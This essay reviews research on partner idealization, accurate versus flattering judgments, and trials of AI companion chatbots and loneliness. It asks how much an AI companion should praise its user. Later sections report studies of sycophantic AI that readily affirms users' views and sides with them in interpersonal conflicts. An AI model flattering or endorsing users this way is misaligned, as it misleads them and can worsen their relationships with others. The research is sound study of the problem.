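Murray and Swann both compared people's self-views with what their partners privately reported. The psychologist Jennifer Tomlinson studied what happens when people believe that their partner idealizes them, which is closer to the situation of a user whose companion praises her openly. Tomlinson and four colleagues, including John Holmes, a co-author of Murray's studies, ran an experiment with 99 dating couples and surveyed 89 married and 156 dating couples, according to Colgate University's *Professor Jennifer Tomlinson examines peril of putting romantic partner on a pedestal*.

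Live Science's *Why You Shouldn't Put Your Partner on a Pedestal* describes the experiment. Both members of a couple sat in the same room and filled out questionnaires they believed were identical. In half the couples, they were. In the other half, one person had to list the partner's "extremely valuable and positive" qualities, and could stop at one if no others came to mind. The partner's sheet asked for 30 objects in their bedroom, so the partner started writing at once and appeared to have a lot to praise.

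The couple then sat on a couch covered with a striped blanket, and the researchers counted the stripes between them. People who thought their partner had over-idealized them sat an average of 8.44 centimetres further away than people in the other couples.

The researchers assigned the questionnaires, so the trick probably caused the extra distance, but perhaps not by making people feel over-idealized. Someone who has listed four good qualities while her boyfriend fills a page may feel guilty, or worry that he likes her more than she likes him. He also hadn't praised her, so the experiment tested the effect of what she imagined he was writing.

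In the surveys, satisfaction rose with perceived idealization up to a point and then fell. The happiest people thought their partner's opinion of them was a little higher than their own. Those who felt more idealized than that tended to think their partner didn't know them and expected things they couldn't or didn't want to deliver. They were also less willing to make accommodations for the relationship, perhaps because, as Tomlinson told Live Science, they felt they had more power in it.

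An earlier version of the research found that the curve depends on what the partner admires. For her dissertation, *Perceived partner idealization*, Tomlinson (2010) surveyed 159 students and found that the benefits of feeling idealized mostly kept rising for personality traits but reversed at high levels for abilities. She also tried to induce over-idealization in 70 dating couples. This made people more afraid that their partner would discover their true selves and left them feeling less autonomous, but did not significantly affect their positive views of the relationship.

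If this difference holds for companions, "you're kind" is a safer compliment than "you're a brilliant writer", because an editor can reject a user's short story, but few events would prove that she is unkind. The best level of praise would also depend on how each user sees herself. A companion that calls everyone brilliant will be close to that level for a confident user and far above it for someone who thinks she is slow.

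### Doubting the praise

People may also reject praise because they think the speaker is just being nice. In a series of studies by Lemay and Clark (2008), summarized in the blog post *Does expressing relationship insecurities perpetuate them?*, people who said they had revealed their vulnerabilities to a partner believed that the partner saw them as vulnerable. They therefore doubted that the partner's responses were authentic, since most people tread carefully around someone fragile. These doubts predicted feeling rejected, which in turn predicted belittling the partner and expressing more vulnerability.

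Most of the evidence for this chain is correlational, but Lemay and Clark tested one link by experiment. When they led people to think a new acquaintance saw them as vulnerable, those people became more doubtful that the acquaintance's expressions of emotion were genuine.

Users often confide in a companion when they feel worst about themselves. If a user writes that she is a failure and the companion answers that she is brilliant, she can easily dismiss the compliment as an attempt to comfort her. More reassurance could then make her more suspicious. She would find praise harder to dismiss if she hadn't been asking for comfort, or if the companion had told her last week that the ending of her story didn't work.

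### Feeling known

Schroeder and Fishbach (2023), in *Feeling known predicts relationship satisfaction*, compared people's belief that they are known by someone close to them with their belief that they know that person. They asked 406 people how accurately a parent or sibling knew things like their moods and life goals, and how accurately they knew the same things about that relative. In a regression that included both beliefs, feeling known predicted relationship satisfaction much more strongly than feeling that one knew the relative, with standardized coefficients of .59 and .18. Among 100 people in romantic relationships, the coefficients were .64 and .03.

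In another study, Schroeder and Fishbach asked 403 people to think of a friend. Some had to choose a friend who knew them better than they knew the friend, and others had to choose a friend they knew better than the friend knew them. The first group was slightly more satisfied with the friendship, averaging 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 for the second. These results suggest that a user who tells her AI companion everything could be quite content even if she has little to learn about it in return.

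Schroeder and Fishbach think that feeling known matters because people want support, and a partner has to know someone's goals to support them. Consistent with this, feeling known was not the stronger predictor in relationships where people received little support.

This research somewhat favors self-verification, but it doesn't settle the dispute between its supporters and Murray, because Schroeder and Fishbach compared being known with knowing one's partner, not with being admired. They also measured whether people believed their partners knew them, and they note that these beliefs often don't match what partners actually know. A companion that mentions a user's sister and test results at the right moment may make the user feel known while badly misjudging her talent.

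Knowing her could be difficult. Talaifar and colleagues (2020) list people with low self-esteem among those whom others understand least, and report that several attempts to improve such understanding have failed.

### Praise that people can accept

Ashokkumar and Swann do not recommend simply agreeing with people who think they are worthless. The wish for self-verification can lead people to put up with spouses who belittle them and employers who exploit them. A companion that confirmed a user's contempt for herself might seem honest to her and still harm her.

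They suggest acknowledging the faults a person sees in herself while also drawing her attention to her good qualities. In one study, people with low self-esteem wrote about why their partner had once admired them. They became happier and thought better of themselves and their relationships, and the effects lasted at least two weeks. But asking someone to reflect on the general meaning of a compliment can backfire, because she may compare it with her low opinion of herself and decide that it is wrong. When people with low self-esteem thought of a compliment as about a specific act, they enjoyed it as much as anyone else.

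Ashokkumar and Swann caution that researchers have shown only short-term benefits from such methods. Still, a user who believes she is selfish will probably find it easier to accept "you were harsh with your sister on Monday, and you rang her on Tuesday to apologize" than "you're such a generous person".

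## The case for high general regard with accurate particulars

Murray and Swann may both be right, but about different judgments. A woman can think her husband is a wonderful man while knowing that he is untidy and bad with money. He then has both the admiration Murray thinks people need and a wife who knows him, as Swann thinks she should. The psychologists Lisa Neff and Benjamin Karney argue that the strongest marriages combine high general regard with accurate judgment of particulars. On their view, an AI companion could think very highly of its user as long as it judged her short story accurately.

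### Newlyweds who know each other

In *Judgments of a relationship partner* (2002), Neff and Karney reported that spouses tended to judge each other's specific qualities accurately while thinking too well of each other overall. Their *To know you is to love you* (2005) reports two longitudinal studies of how such judgments relate to the course of a marriage. Newlyweds rated themselves and each other on traits such as intelligence and tidiness. A wife counted as accurate if her ratings of her husband matched his ratings of himself.

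The blog post *More relationships* (2006) reports that most newlyweds studied had an inflated opinion of their partner as a whole, but varied considerably in how accurately they judged their partner's particular qualities. Wives who judged these qualities more accurately were more supportive, felt more in control in the marriage and were less likely to divorce. Husbands' accuracy did not predict any of these outcomes.

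The blogger at first thought the lesson was that people who are dating should learn to see their partners accurately. One of the two psychologists replied that this left out half of the point, since newlyweds need to understand each other's strengths and weaknesses and then "globally to love the heck out of each other". The psychologist added that couples who loved each other without that understanding did worse, and couples without the global love did worst.

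The claim about couples without global love is hard to support from these studies. Lackenbauer, Campbell and colleagues (2010) point out in *The unique and combined benefits of accuracy and positive bias in relationships* that nearly all the newlyweds Neff and Karney studied adored each other, so Neff and Karney couldn't test what happens when someone sees a partner accurately and doesn't think much of them.

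Accuracy could plausibly improve support. A wife who knows that her husband panics over forms will help him with the tax return, which she would leave to him if she thought he was good at everything. But a husband who talks openly about his worries might make his wife both better informed and more supportive, even if her accuracy isn't what makes her supportive. The divorce result has a similar weakness. *Assessing self–other agreement and dyadic adjustment in marital dyads* also found extreme disagreement between divorcing spouses about what each of them was like, but people going through a divorce may have stopped trying to be fair. Neff and Karney's evidence is better on this point because they started with newlyweds.

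As Lackenbauer and colleagues note, Neff and Karney studied people who judged their partners more or less accurately, and did not ask how it felt to be judged that way. A companion's user is the one being judged, but she may still benefit from its accuracy, because she is also the one who receives its support. Luo and Snider (2009), in *Accuracy and Biases in Newlyweds' Perceptions of Each Other*, studied both the person judging and the person being judged in 288 newlywed couples. People were more satisfied if they judged their spouse accurately and, separately, if they judged their spouse favourably. They were also more satisfied if their spouse judged them accurately.

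### How a judgment can be both biased and accurate

It may seem that anyone who overrates a partner must be inaccurate. But researchers measure two different things when they compare a partner's ratings with a person's self-ratings:

bias = average of (partner's rating − self-rating)

tracking accuracy = correlation between the partner's ratings and the self-ratings across traits

Lackenbauer and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Garth Fletcher, in which Tom rates himself 4, 5, 5 and 6 out of 10 on four traits. In this table, the first two sets of ratings by Tom's girlfriend are Fletcher's, and the last is an addition.

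| Girlfriend's ratings of Tom | Bias | Tracking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 6, 7 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 7, 5, 7, 5 | +1 | −.71 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | +4 | undefined |

If she rates him 5, 6, 6 and 7, she is a point too generous on every trait but ranks his traits correctly. If she rates him 7, 5, 7 and 5, she is just as generous on average but gets the order badly wrong, giving one of her highest ratings to the trait he considers his weakest. If she gives him 9 for everything, her ratings don't vary, so they can't be correlated with his.

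Hillary's ratings of Bill in the earlier example have a tracking accuracy of about .64, because she was more generous about his moodiness than about his patience or kindness, and not generous at all about his wit.

A companion can therefore be generous and accurate only up to a point. Tom's girlfriend could add up to four points to each rating and keep the order intact. Beyond that, his best trait can't be rated any higher, and the gap between it and the others shrinks. A companion that tells its user she is brilliant at everything has reached this limit, so she can't learn from it whether her plots are better than her dialogue.

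Tom may also be wrong about himself. *Love isn't blind* (Manis, 2022) describes a study in which romantic partners judged people's abilities about as accurately as those people judged their own. So, at least for abilities, a self-rating isn't obviously a better standard than a partner's rating.

Most couples judge each other fairly accurately. *Through the Eyes of Love* (Fletcher and Kerr, 2010) pooled studies of heterosexual couples that compared people's judgments with an outside benchmark. The average effect for tracking accuracy was r = .47 across 98 studies, while the average positive bias was only r = .09 across 48 studies. People were slightly too negative about matters such as love and communication. In the 38 studies that measured both, accuracy and bias were uncorrelated, so studies that found rosier judgments did not tend to find less accurate ones.

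Some of this accuracy may be luck. A tidy woman who assumes that her husband is like her will be right if he happens to be tidy, even if she has never noticed his habits. *A meta-analytic review of accuracy and bias in romantic partner perceptions* (LaBuda and Gere, 2023) separated such projection from real tracking and found that projection was stronger, with a standardized coefficient of .42, against .24 for tracking. *Honesty and openness are the primary personality traits that long-term couples share* (Dolan, 2026) reports that long-term spouses also project.

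LaBuda and Gere also found that the average bias was almost exactly zero (d = −0.006), so idealization is evidently less universal than Murray's couples might suggest. Some bias is unflattering. In June 2026, PsyPost reported on a study of 226 newlywed couples, in which people tended to think their partners were more insecure about close relationships than the partners said they were. But in LaBuda and Gere's review, people with a more positive bias reported better relationships, at least when the bias was about something other than how the couple interacted.

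The review by Fletcher and Kerr found an average correlation of just .03 between accuracy and relationship satisfaction. Murray had likewise found that couples were no happier when they agreed on the order of a person's traits, which amounts to tracking accuracy. If accurate particulars are good for couples, why are they so weakly related to satisfaction?

One possible answer is that people can't easily tell how accurate their partners are. Lackenbauer and colleagues cite evidence that people are quite good at noticing a partner's bias. They suspect it is harder for people to notice whether a partner ranks their traits in the right order, because that requires comparing two whole lists. In their own experiment, they showed participants the comparison, so participants didn't have to make it themselves.

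### Showing people what their partner thinks

Lackenbauer and colleagues recruited 55 heterosexual couples at a large university in Ontario. Participants were 21.5 years old on average and had been with their partners for about 22 months, and nearly all were dating rather than married. In separate rooms, partners each rated themselves and each other on ten traits related to warmth and intimacy. The scale ran from 1 (the bottom 5% of students of the same age and sex) to 10 (the top 5%).

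The computer then displayed a graph for three minutes. A dotted line showed the participant's real self-ratings, and a solid line, which the experimenter had made up, supposedly showed the partner's ratings of the participant. The researchers randomly assigned each couple to one of four versions of the solid line, with high or low accuracy and high or low bias. In the high-accuracy versions the two lines rose and fell together, with an average correlation of .90, compared with .37 in the low-accuracy versions. In the high-bias versions the solid line averaged 1.66 points higher than the dotted line, and in the low-bias versions the gap was only 0.08. For ethical reasons, nobody saw a partner's line that was lower overall than their own.

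Participants then rated how secure, close and satisfying their relationship was, using 12 statements scored from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded 14 people because of technical failures or trouble understanding the graph, which left 96. Flattering feedback raised the average score from 5.81 to 6.11 (d = .50, or half a standard deviation), and accurate feedback raised it from 5.79 to 6.14 (d = .58).

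Leaving aside small adjustments for sex and the length of the relationship, the fitted model was:

score = 5.98 + .17 × accuracy + .16 × bias − .01 × accuracy × bias

Accuracy and bias are each +1 if high and −1 if low. The last term is close to zero, which means that flattery helped about as much when it was accurate as when it wasn't. Putting in the values gives these predictions:

| | Low bias | High bias |
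|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | 5.64 | 5.98 |
| High accuracy | 6.00 | 6.30 |

People who got accurate but unflattering feedback were about as happy as people who got flattering but inaccurate feedback, and people whose feedback was both accurate and flattering were happiest. However, the evidence that the combination is better than either alone is weaker than the table suggests. The group that got both was clearly happier than the average of the other three groups, but one of those groups got neither. Compared with the two groups that got only one, the difference just missed the usual standard of significance (p = .06).

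Accuracy and bias also separately affected answers to other questions. People who received accurate feedback felt better understood (6.10 vs. 5.49, d = .77), and bias made no difference. People who received flattering feedback expected the relationship to last longer (6.29 vs. 5.54 on a scale from "a week or so" to "decades", d = .54), and accuracy made no significant difference.

The result for feeling understood fits poorly with self-verification theory. These participants learned that their partners rated them more than a point and a half too high, yet they felt no less understood. Their feeling of being understood depended instead on whether the partner got the pattern of ratings right. Accuracy also made the feedback slightly more believable, although nearly everyone believed it.

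This is some of the best evidence on how it feels to receive a favourable opinion, because people were randomly assigned which kind they received. But it measures a mood a few minutes after an unusual event. Some of the 12 statements are also about being known, such as the statement that the partners see each other for who they really are, so accurate feedback could raise the score almost by definition. The researchers checked whether these statements followed a different pattern from the rest, and found that a single underlying factor accounted for about 85% of the variation.

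Other couples might react differently. In an earlier experiment that Lackenbauer and colleagues describe, Katz and Beach (2000) gave people feedback that supposedly came from potential dates. People again preferred feedback that was both accurate and flattering, but in this experiment accuracy mattered more when the feedback was not flattering.

Lackenbauer's flattering partners also differ from Neff and Karney's ideal spouse, who thinks her husband is a marvellous man and correctly rates his tidiness at 3. The flattering partner in the experiment would rate it at nearly 5, and everything else too high by a similar amount. A companion like the ideal spouse would be fond of a user and still tell her that her dialogue is stiff, while one like the flattering partner would tell her that her dialogue is good and her plots are superb. The experiment supports inflated ratings, at least for feelings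 and for traits like warmth, but it did not test whether anyone made worse decisions as a result.

### When generosity lets problems grow

A wife who sees her husband's faults clearly needs some way to keep thinking he is wonderful. She can explain the faults charitably, for instance by deciding that he snapped at her because he was tired, or she can decide that his temper doesn't affect her overall opinion of him. *Evaluating Benevolent Cognitions as a Strategy of Relationship Maintenance* (McNulty, O'Mara and Karney, 2008) studied both habits in 251 new marriages over the first four years.

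At any one time, generous interpretations looked most useful in marriages with frequent bad behaviour and severe problems, where spouses who made them were more satisfied than those who didn't. Over four years, though, generosity benefited only the healthier marriages. In the troubled ones, generous spouses became dissatisfied faster because their problems got worse. McNulty and colleagues think generosity weakened their motivation to deal with the problems directly.

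A wife loses little by blaming a long day when her husband forgets to buy milk. If he gambles away the rent and she explains it the same way, she may stay content until the next month's rent is gone too. A researcher who surveyed the couple only once, soon after the first loss, might conclude that her generosity was helping. A company could make the same mistake if it judges its AI companion by how users feel this week.

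These results also cast doubt on the view that general regard should be independent of the particulars. Keeping one's overall opinion of the relationship separate from bad experiences is close to what Neff and Karney recommend, and it is one of the habits that backfired. The view may still hold if we add that a spouse must act on the faults she sees. She can adore her husband and still take charge of the bank account, but seeing his faults accurately would give her little protection if she did nothing about them.

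McNulty found similar patterns for other kinds of positivity. *Good Medicine* reproduces the result of an earlier study by McNulty and Karney, in which spouses with good relationship skills stayed more satisfied if they expected their marriage to go well. Among spouses with poor skills, high expectations led to steeper declines in satisfaction, and those who expected less were more stable.

Live Science's *Tough Love* describes research in which McNulty followed 72 newlywed couples for five years and another 135 newlyweds for one. Couples with severe problems did better if they were slightly more negative towards each other. McNulty thinks criticism is unpleasant at the time but may motivate a partner to change. In a separate study from 2008, he found that very forgiving couples did well only if the partners did not behave badly.

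None of this research was experimental, and spouses who blame each other may differ in other ways from those who don't. The evidence is also mostly about what happens to the person being generous. A companion can't become disillusioned as a spouse can, because it doesn't have to live with the user's faults. But the user and her sister do, and if the companion puts her temper down to stress every week, their quarrels may get worse.

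### What counts as a particular

The view depends on a line between general and particular judgments that nobody has drawn clearly. Neff and Karney treated intelligence as a specific quality, but Murray included it among the traits on which people idealize their partners. "Kind" is more particular than "wonderful" but more general than "kind to your sister", which is more general than "you rang her on Tuesday". Without an independent way to place the line, supporters could call flattery general or particular depending on whether it helped or harmed, and no result would count against their view.

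One way to distinguish general regard from particulars is by what someone will do with the judgment. "You're good with money" is a pleasantry at a birthday party, but it is a particular if the person hearing it is about to take over her parents' finances. Lackenbauer and colleagues similarly suggest that people may want accuracy while making an important decision about their relationship and positive bias while carrying it out. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why the same compliment can be welcome at one time and harmful at another.

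People seem to want accuracy about the traits that are harder to check. Lackenbauer and colleagues cite a study by Campbell (2005) in which people responded well to flattery about traits that others can easily judge, and to accuracy about traits that others find difficult to judge. Perhaps people feel well known when a partner notices something that most people miss. Whatever the reason, what people enjoy hearing is a poor guide to where a companion needs to be accurate.

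General regard can stay high even when most of the particulars are bad. Suppose a wife accurately rates her husband 8 for kindness, 2 for tidiness and 2 for punctuality. The plain average is 4, but if kindness makes up 80% of her overall opinion and the other two make up 10% each, the result is 6.8. She has a high opinion of him without any false beliefs about his traits, because she cares most about what he does well. But no set of weights can raise her opinion above his best rating. If he were a 3 for kindness, she would have to overrate him, think less of him or love him for reasons unrelated to ratings.

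People can also say they think highly of a partner without quite feeling it. Florida State University's *Wedded bliss or miss?* describes a study in which McNulty and colleagues compared what newlyweds said about their marriages with their gut reactions. The two didn't always match, and it was the gut reactions that predicted how happy people remained. A husband who criticizes his wife all day and tells her every night that she's marvellous may not feel the general regard he expresses.

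People may not need their partners to know them well, either. Pollmann and Finkenauer (2009), in *Investigating the role of two types of understanding in relationship well-being*, concluded that feeling understood matters more for a relationship than what partners actually know about each other. This fits the weak overall link between accuracy and satisfaction.

A companion could offer a user steady liking instead of rating her. Liking needs no evidence, so it can continue even if she writes many bad short stories. But it doesn't describe her. Murray's couples seem to have grown into their partners' flattering opinions of them, and "I like talking with you" gives a user no opinion to grow into. To have that effect, the companion would have to tell her something good about herself that she doesn't yet believe and that could be wrong.

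## The case that a warm companion helps its user

A companion may still help its user change by liking her steadily, without flattering her. In the 1950s the American psychologist Carl Rogers argued that people change most readily when someone accepts them without judging them. He called this acceptance unconditional positive regard and considered it one of the conditions that make psychotherapy work.

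### Acceptance without praise

Rogers thought many people learn in childhood that affection has conditions. A girl whose parents turn cold whenever she is angry may conclude that she is worth something only when she is calm. As an adult, she explains her anger away because admitting it would make her feel worthless, so she never deals with it. A therapist who likes her just as much after hearing about the anger makes it safer for her to admit it.

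A companion might do the same for the user who quarrelled with her sister. If it likes her whether or not she was in the right, she can admit that she started the quarrel out of jealousy without risking its affection. She can then think about the jealousy instead of defending herself.

Praise works differently because it is a judgment. Rogers contrasted unconditional positive regard with an attitude that finds a person good in some ways and bad in others. He warned that even a favourable evaluation can be threatening, because it implies that the person giving it also has the right to judge you unfavourably. If a companion admires a user for her kindness, she has a reason not to tell it the cruellest thing she said. Rogers's theory therefore supports steady liking, and perhaps charitable interpretation, but gives little support to inflated ratings.

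Rogers also required the therapist to feel the regard, which an AI may be unable to do. He predicted that people who feel accepted become more honest with themselves, but experiments with AI companions have mostly measured whether people feel less lonely.

### Fifteen minutes with a companion

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments. In one, people spent 15 minutes either talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier.

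The researchers excluded about half of the 601 participants, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question, but the results held when they ignored that question. Only 54 people talked to the chatbot and 46 to a person, too few to establish that the two are equally good. The chatbot had instructions to be creative, interesting and very talkative, but no instruction to admire anyone.

In a week-long experiment, 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations and had instructions to be caring without being too enthusiastic. Another 362 people only reported how lonely they were. Among the chatbot users, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a conversation to 30.7 after it. But it is not clear that this relief built up over the week, because loneliness declined from day to day at least as fast among the people who only reported it.

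### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues suspected that companions help by making people feel heard, meaning they feel that someone has understood their thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. They randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three chatbots built on the same language model.

| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard (0–100) |
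|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 |
| Formal general assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 |
| Assistant for sums, units and grammar only | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the general assistant did. The researchers estimated that feeling heard accounted for nearly all of this difference. People felt 45.8 points more heard by the companion, and each of those points was associated with about 0.133 points of extra relief from loneliness, which multiplies out to 6.1 points. The chatbot's competence at managing the conversation mattered much less.

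This calculation shows only that feeling heard could explain the relief. Researchers can't randomly assign people to feel heard, and participants rated the chatbot and their own loneliness in the same sitting, so anyone who had enjoyed the chat might have given better answers to both. The comparison may also partly reflect harm from the assistant's coldness. The assistant had instructions to avoid personal interaction, and while it composed a reply the screen showed "Processing your request, please wait". Someone who wanted to talk about her day may well have felt rebuffed.

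If feeling heard does explain the relief, a companion could provide it without flattering its user. It could listen to her account of the quarrel, show that it has understood, and still think she was unfair. This also fits Schroeder and Fishbach's finding that people are happier in relationships where they feel known.

Agreement can also make people feel understood, though. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people on AI systems that frequently affirmed users' views. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. So a user can't easily tell from that feeling alone whether a companion has understood her or only agreed with her.

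### Trials that lasted weeks

Longer trials have been less encouraging. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, studied 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, they exchanged daily messages with a chatbot, texted another randomly chosen first-year student, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a student and around 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

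Sam had instructions to listen actively, show empathy and be a positive, supportive friend. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and that students were in a better mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. But students were more likely to return the care when talking to a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. Similarly, among Murray's couples, admiring a partner was associated with more satisfaction than being admired.

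The two sets of results are compatible. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt right after they finished talking, while Li measured loneliness before and after the two weeks. A companion may make someone feel less lonely for an evening without making her less lonely over time. The students also had hundreds of potential friends nearby, and Li's supervisor, Elizabeth Dunn, told UBC News that companions might still be valuable to more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

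Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Companion users did report a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek company, or it may not have given them enough.

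Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran the most precise test of warmth, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They made five versions of a language model by adjusting its internal activity, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and acted eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

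People rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones on 100-point scales, but no more helpful. They also felt 10.3 points more understood by the warm versions. Moderate warmth appealed to people most, and the warmest version put some of them off, much as Tomlinson's participants were happiest when they felt only slightly idealized. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. People felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warm versions. Four weeks of conversation brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

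### Which kinds of warmth the trials varied

None of these experimenters set out to separate the five kinds of favourable treatment, and most changed several things at once.

| Trial | What differed between the groups | Kinds of favourable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, three chatbots | A caring friend with a name and a memory, or an impersonal assistant | A bundle, mainly steady liking and sympathetic listening |
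| Li | A supportive chatbot, a fellow student or a journal | A bundle, compared with a person or with no conversation |
| Guingrich and Graziano | A companion chatbot or word games | A bundle, compared with no conversation |
| Kirk and colleagues | The strength of relationship-seeking | Closest to steady liking, mixed with humour and claims of feeling |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | How readily the AI affirmed the user's views | Mainly endorsement |

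No entry in the last column isolates inflated ratings or confidence in what a person could become, though either may be part of a bundle. A caring chatbot probably pays some compliments, but these experiments can't show whether the compliments helped. A designer therefore can't learn from them what would happen if a companion stayed affectionate but stopped overpraising the user's short stories.

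### What users say they value

Many users who explain why they like a companion mention being listened to. De Freitas and colleagues collected 14,440 reviews of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. Nearly a fifth of the reviews mentioned loneliness, and 22% of those also mentioned feeling heard, compared with 6.5% of all reviews. One reviewer, whose girlfriend had just left, had nobody else to talk to about it. But people who tried the app once and felt indifferent are less likely to have written a review.

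*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 13 people in relationships with AI companions. Six described past trauma, such as the loss of someone they loved, to explain why the relationship works for them. Eight volunteered that they had autism or ADHD and said this was a key reason it works. Five also had human partners. Most of the interviewees came from online communities devoted to AI relationships, so the sample probably included few people whose companions had disappointed them.

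Other users are more ambivalent. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes online discussions in which people valued the comfort they got from AI but also insisted on the importance of human relationships. One advised fellow users that "at some point, you have to reclaim your time and creativity".

A few users report much greater benefits. In a study cited by *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent their suicide. Such reports have no comparison group, but even a small chance that they are right is a serious argument against making companions cold.

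The same paper discusses companions as a "safe haven", psychologists' term for someone a person turns to in distress. It also discusses whether human peers offer something more, such as a way into a wider circle of friends. Turning to a companion for comfort doesn't by itself make the bond an addiction or a true attachment like a child's to a parent. It also matters whether users miss the companion when it is gone, and whether they keep wanting it even as they enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues found some signs of both.

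### The right to choose an admirer

If an adult knows she is talking to a machine and wants it to adore her, that is arguably her own business. People spend whole evenings reading novels whose heroes exist to please the reader, and nobody asks them to show that it did them good. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with her choices. On this view, a company that refuses to offer an admiring companion, or a government that bans one, treats adults like children.

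The argument is strong when the user wants admiration for comfort or play, but weaker when she relies on it as information. Even if she knows the companion is a machine, she may not know that it would have praised a much worse story, and she needs to know that before she quits her job to write. Endorsement is harder to defend on these grounds because her sister never agreed to it.

A user who picks the more affectionate of two companions after one delightful evening may also be overestimating how much more she will enjoy it than the other. In Kirk's trial, the warm versions lost most of their lead over the cold ones within a month. But people can underestimate chatbots too. De Freitas and colleagues found that people expected less relief from a chatbot than they got.

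Many users keep choosing the same companion. When a new version of the underlying model changes a companion's character, some of the people Lee and colleagues studied rewrite its instructions or move it to another company's system to get the old character back. Their attachment to a particular personality is evidently more than a whim. It also makes them vulnerable, because the company can change that personality without asking them.

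### Whether companions lower well-being

We can respect a user's choice and still ask whether it is good for her. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner".

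People who used the app mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on a seven-point well-being scale than others who used it equally intensively. The gap was wider among heavier users and among those who confided more. Among 237 participants whose chat records were examined, those with a larger share of companionship conversations also had lower well-being. Across the full survey, more intensive users had higher well-being, so the time people spent on the app was not obviously the problem.

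Companion users may be less happy because unhappy people look for companions. People who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, but the pills didn't cause it. One user in the study recalled being called "bad" by foster parents, and anxiously asked whether a chatbot could be a "pretend parent". That unhappiness must have begun long before the conversation. People with fewer close friends and relatives were also more likely to use chatbots for companionship. After adjusting for the size of people's social networks, but not for how intensively they used the app, the gap in well-being was only about a fifth of a point.

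Selection may explain the gap, but that doesn't show that companions help. If companions made up for a lack of friends, we would expect companionship use to look better among people with few friends than among people with many. Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful difference. They also didn't measure how much any chatbot praised its user, so their results concern companionship in general and don't separate the five kinds of favourable treatment.

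*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Increases in social chatbot use predicted later increases in loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and the evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is about as good as the evidence that chatbots make people lonely.

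For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues resurveyed 439 Character.AI users after about a year. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. People who were still heavily engaged at the end had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured engagement, time with others and well-being in the same final survey, so unhappiness could equally have led people to withdraw and talk to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not take the final survey.

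In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the selection problem by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Their mood and broader well-being did not change significantly.

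This is some evidence that AI can crowd out human company, but admiration is unlikely to be the main reason. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection, and some participants said that without AI they had asked family members for recipes. A curt assistant with good recipes could replace those requests to family just as effectively as an admiring one.

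## The case that a flattering AI harms its user

An AI companion can make a user feel less lonely and still lead her to treat other people worse. If it persuades her that her sister was to blame for their quarrel, she may feel better but never call her sister. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested for this kind of harm. The best known are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026).

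### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models three sets of prompts. The first contained about 3,000 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all 2,000. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

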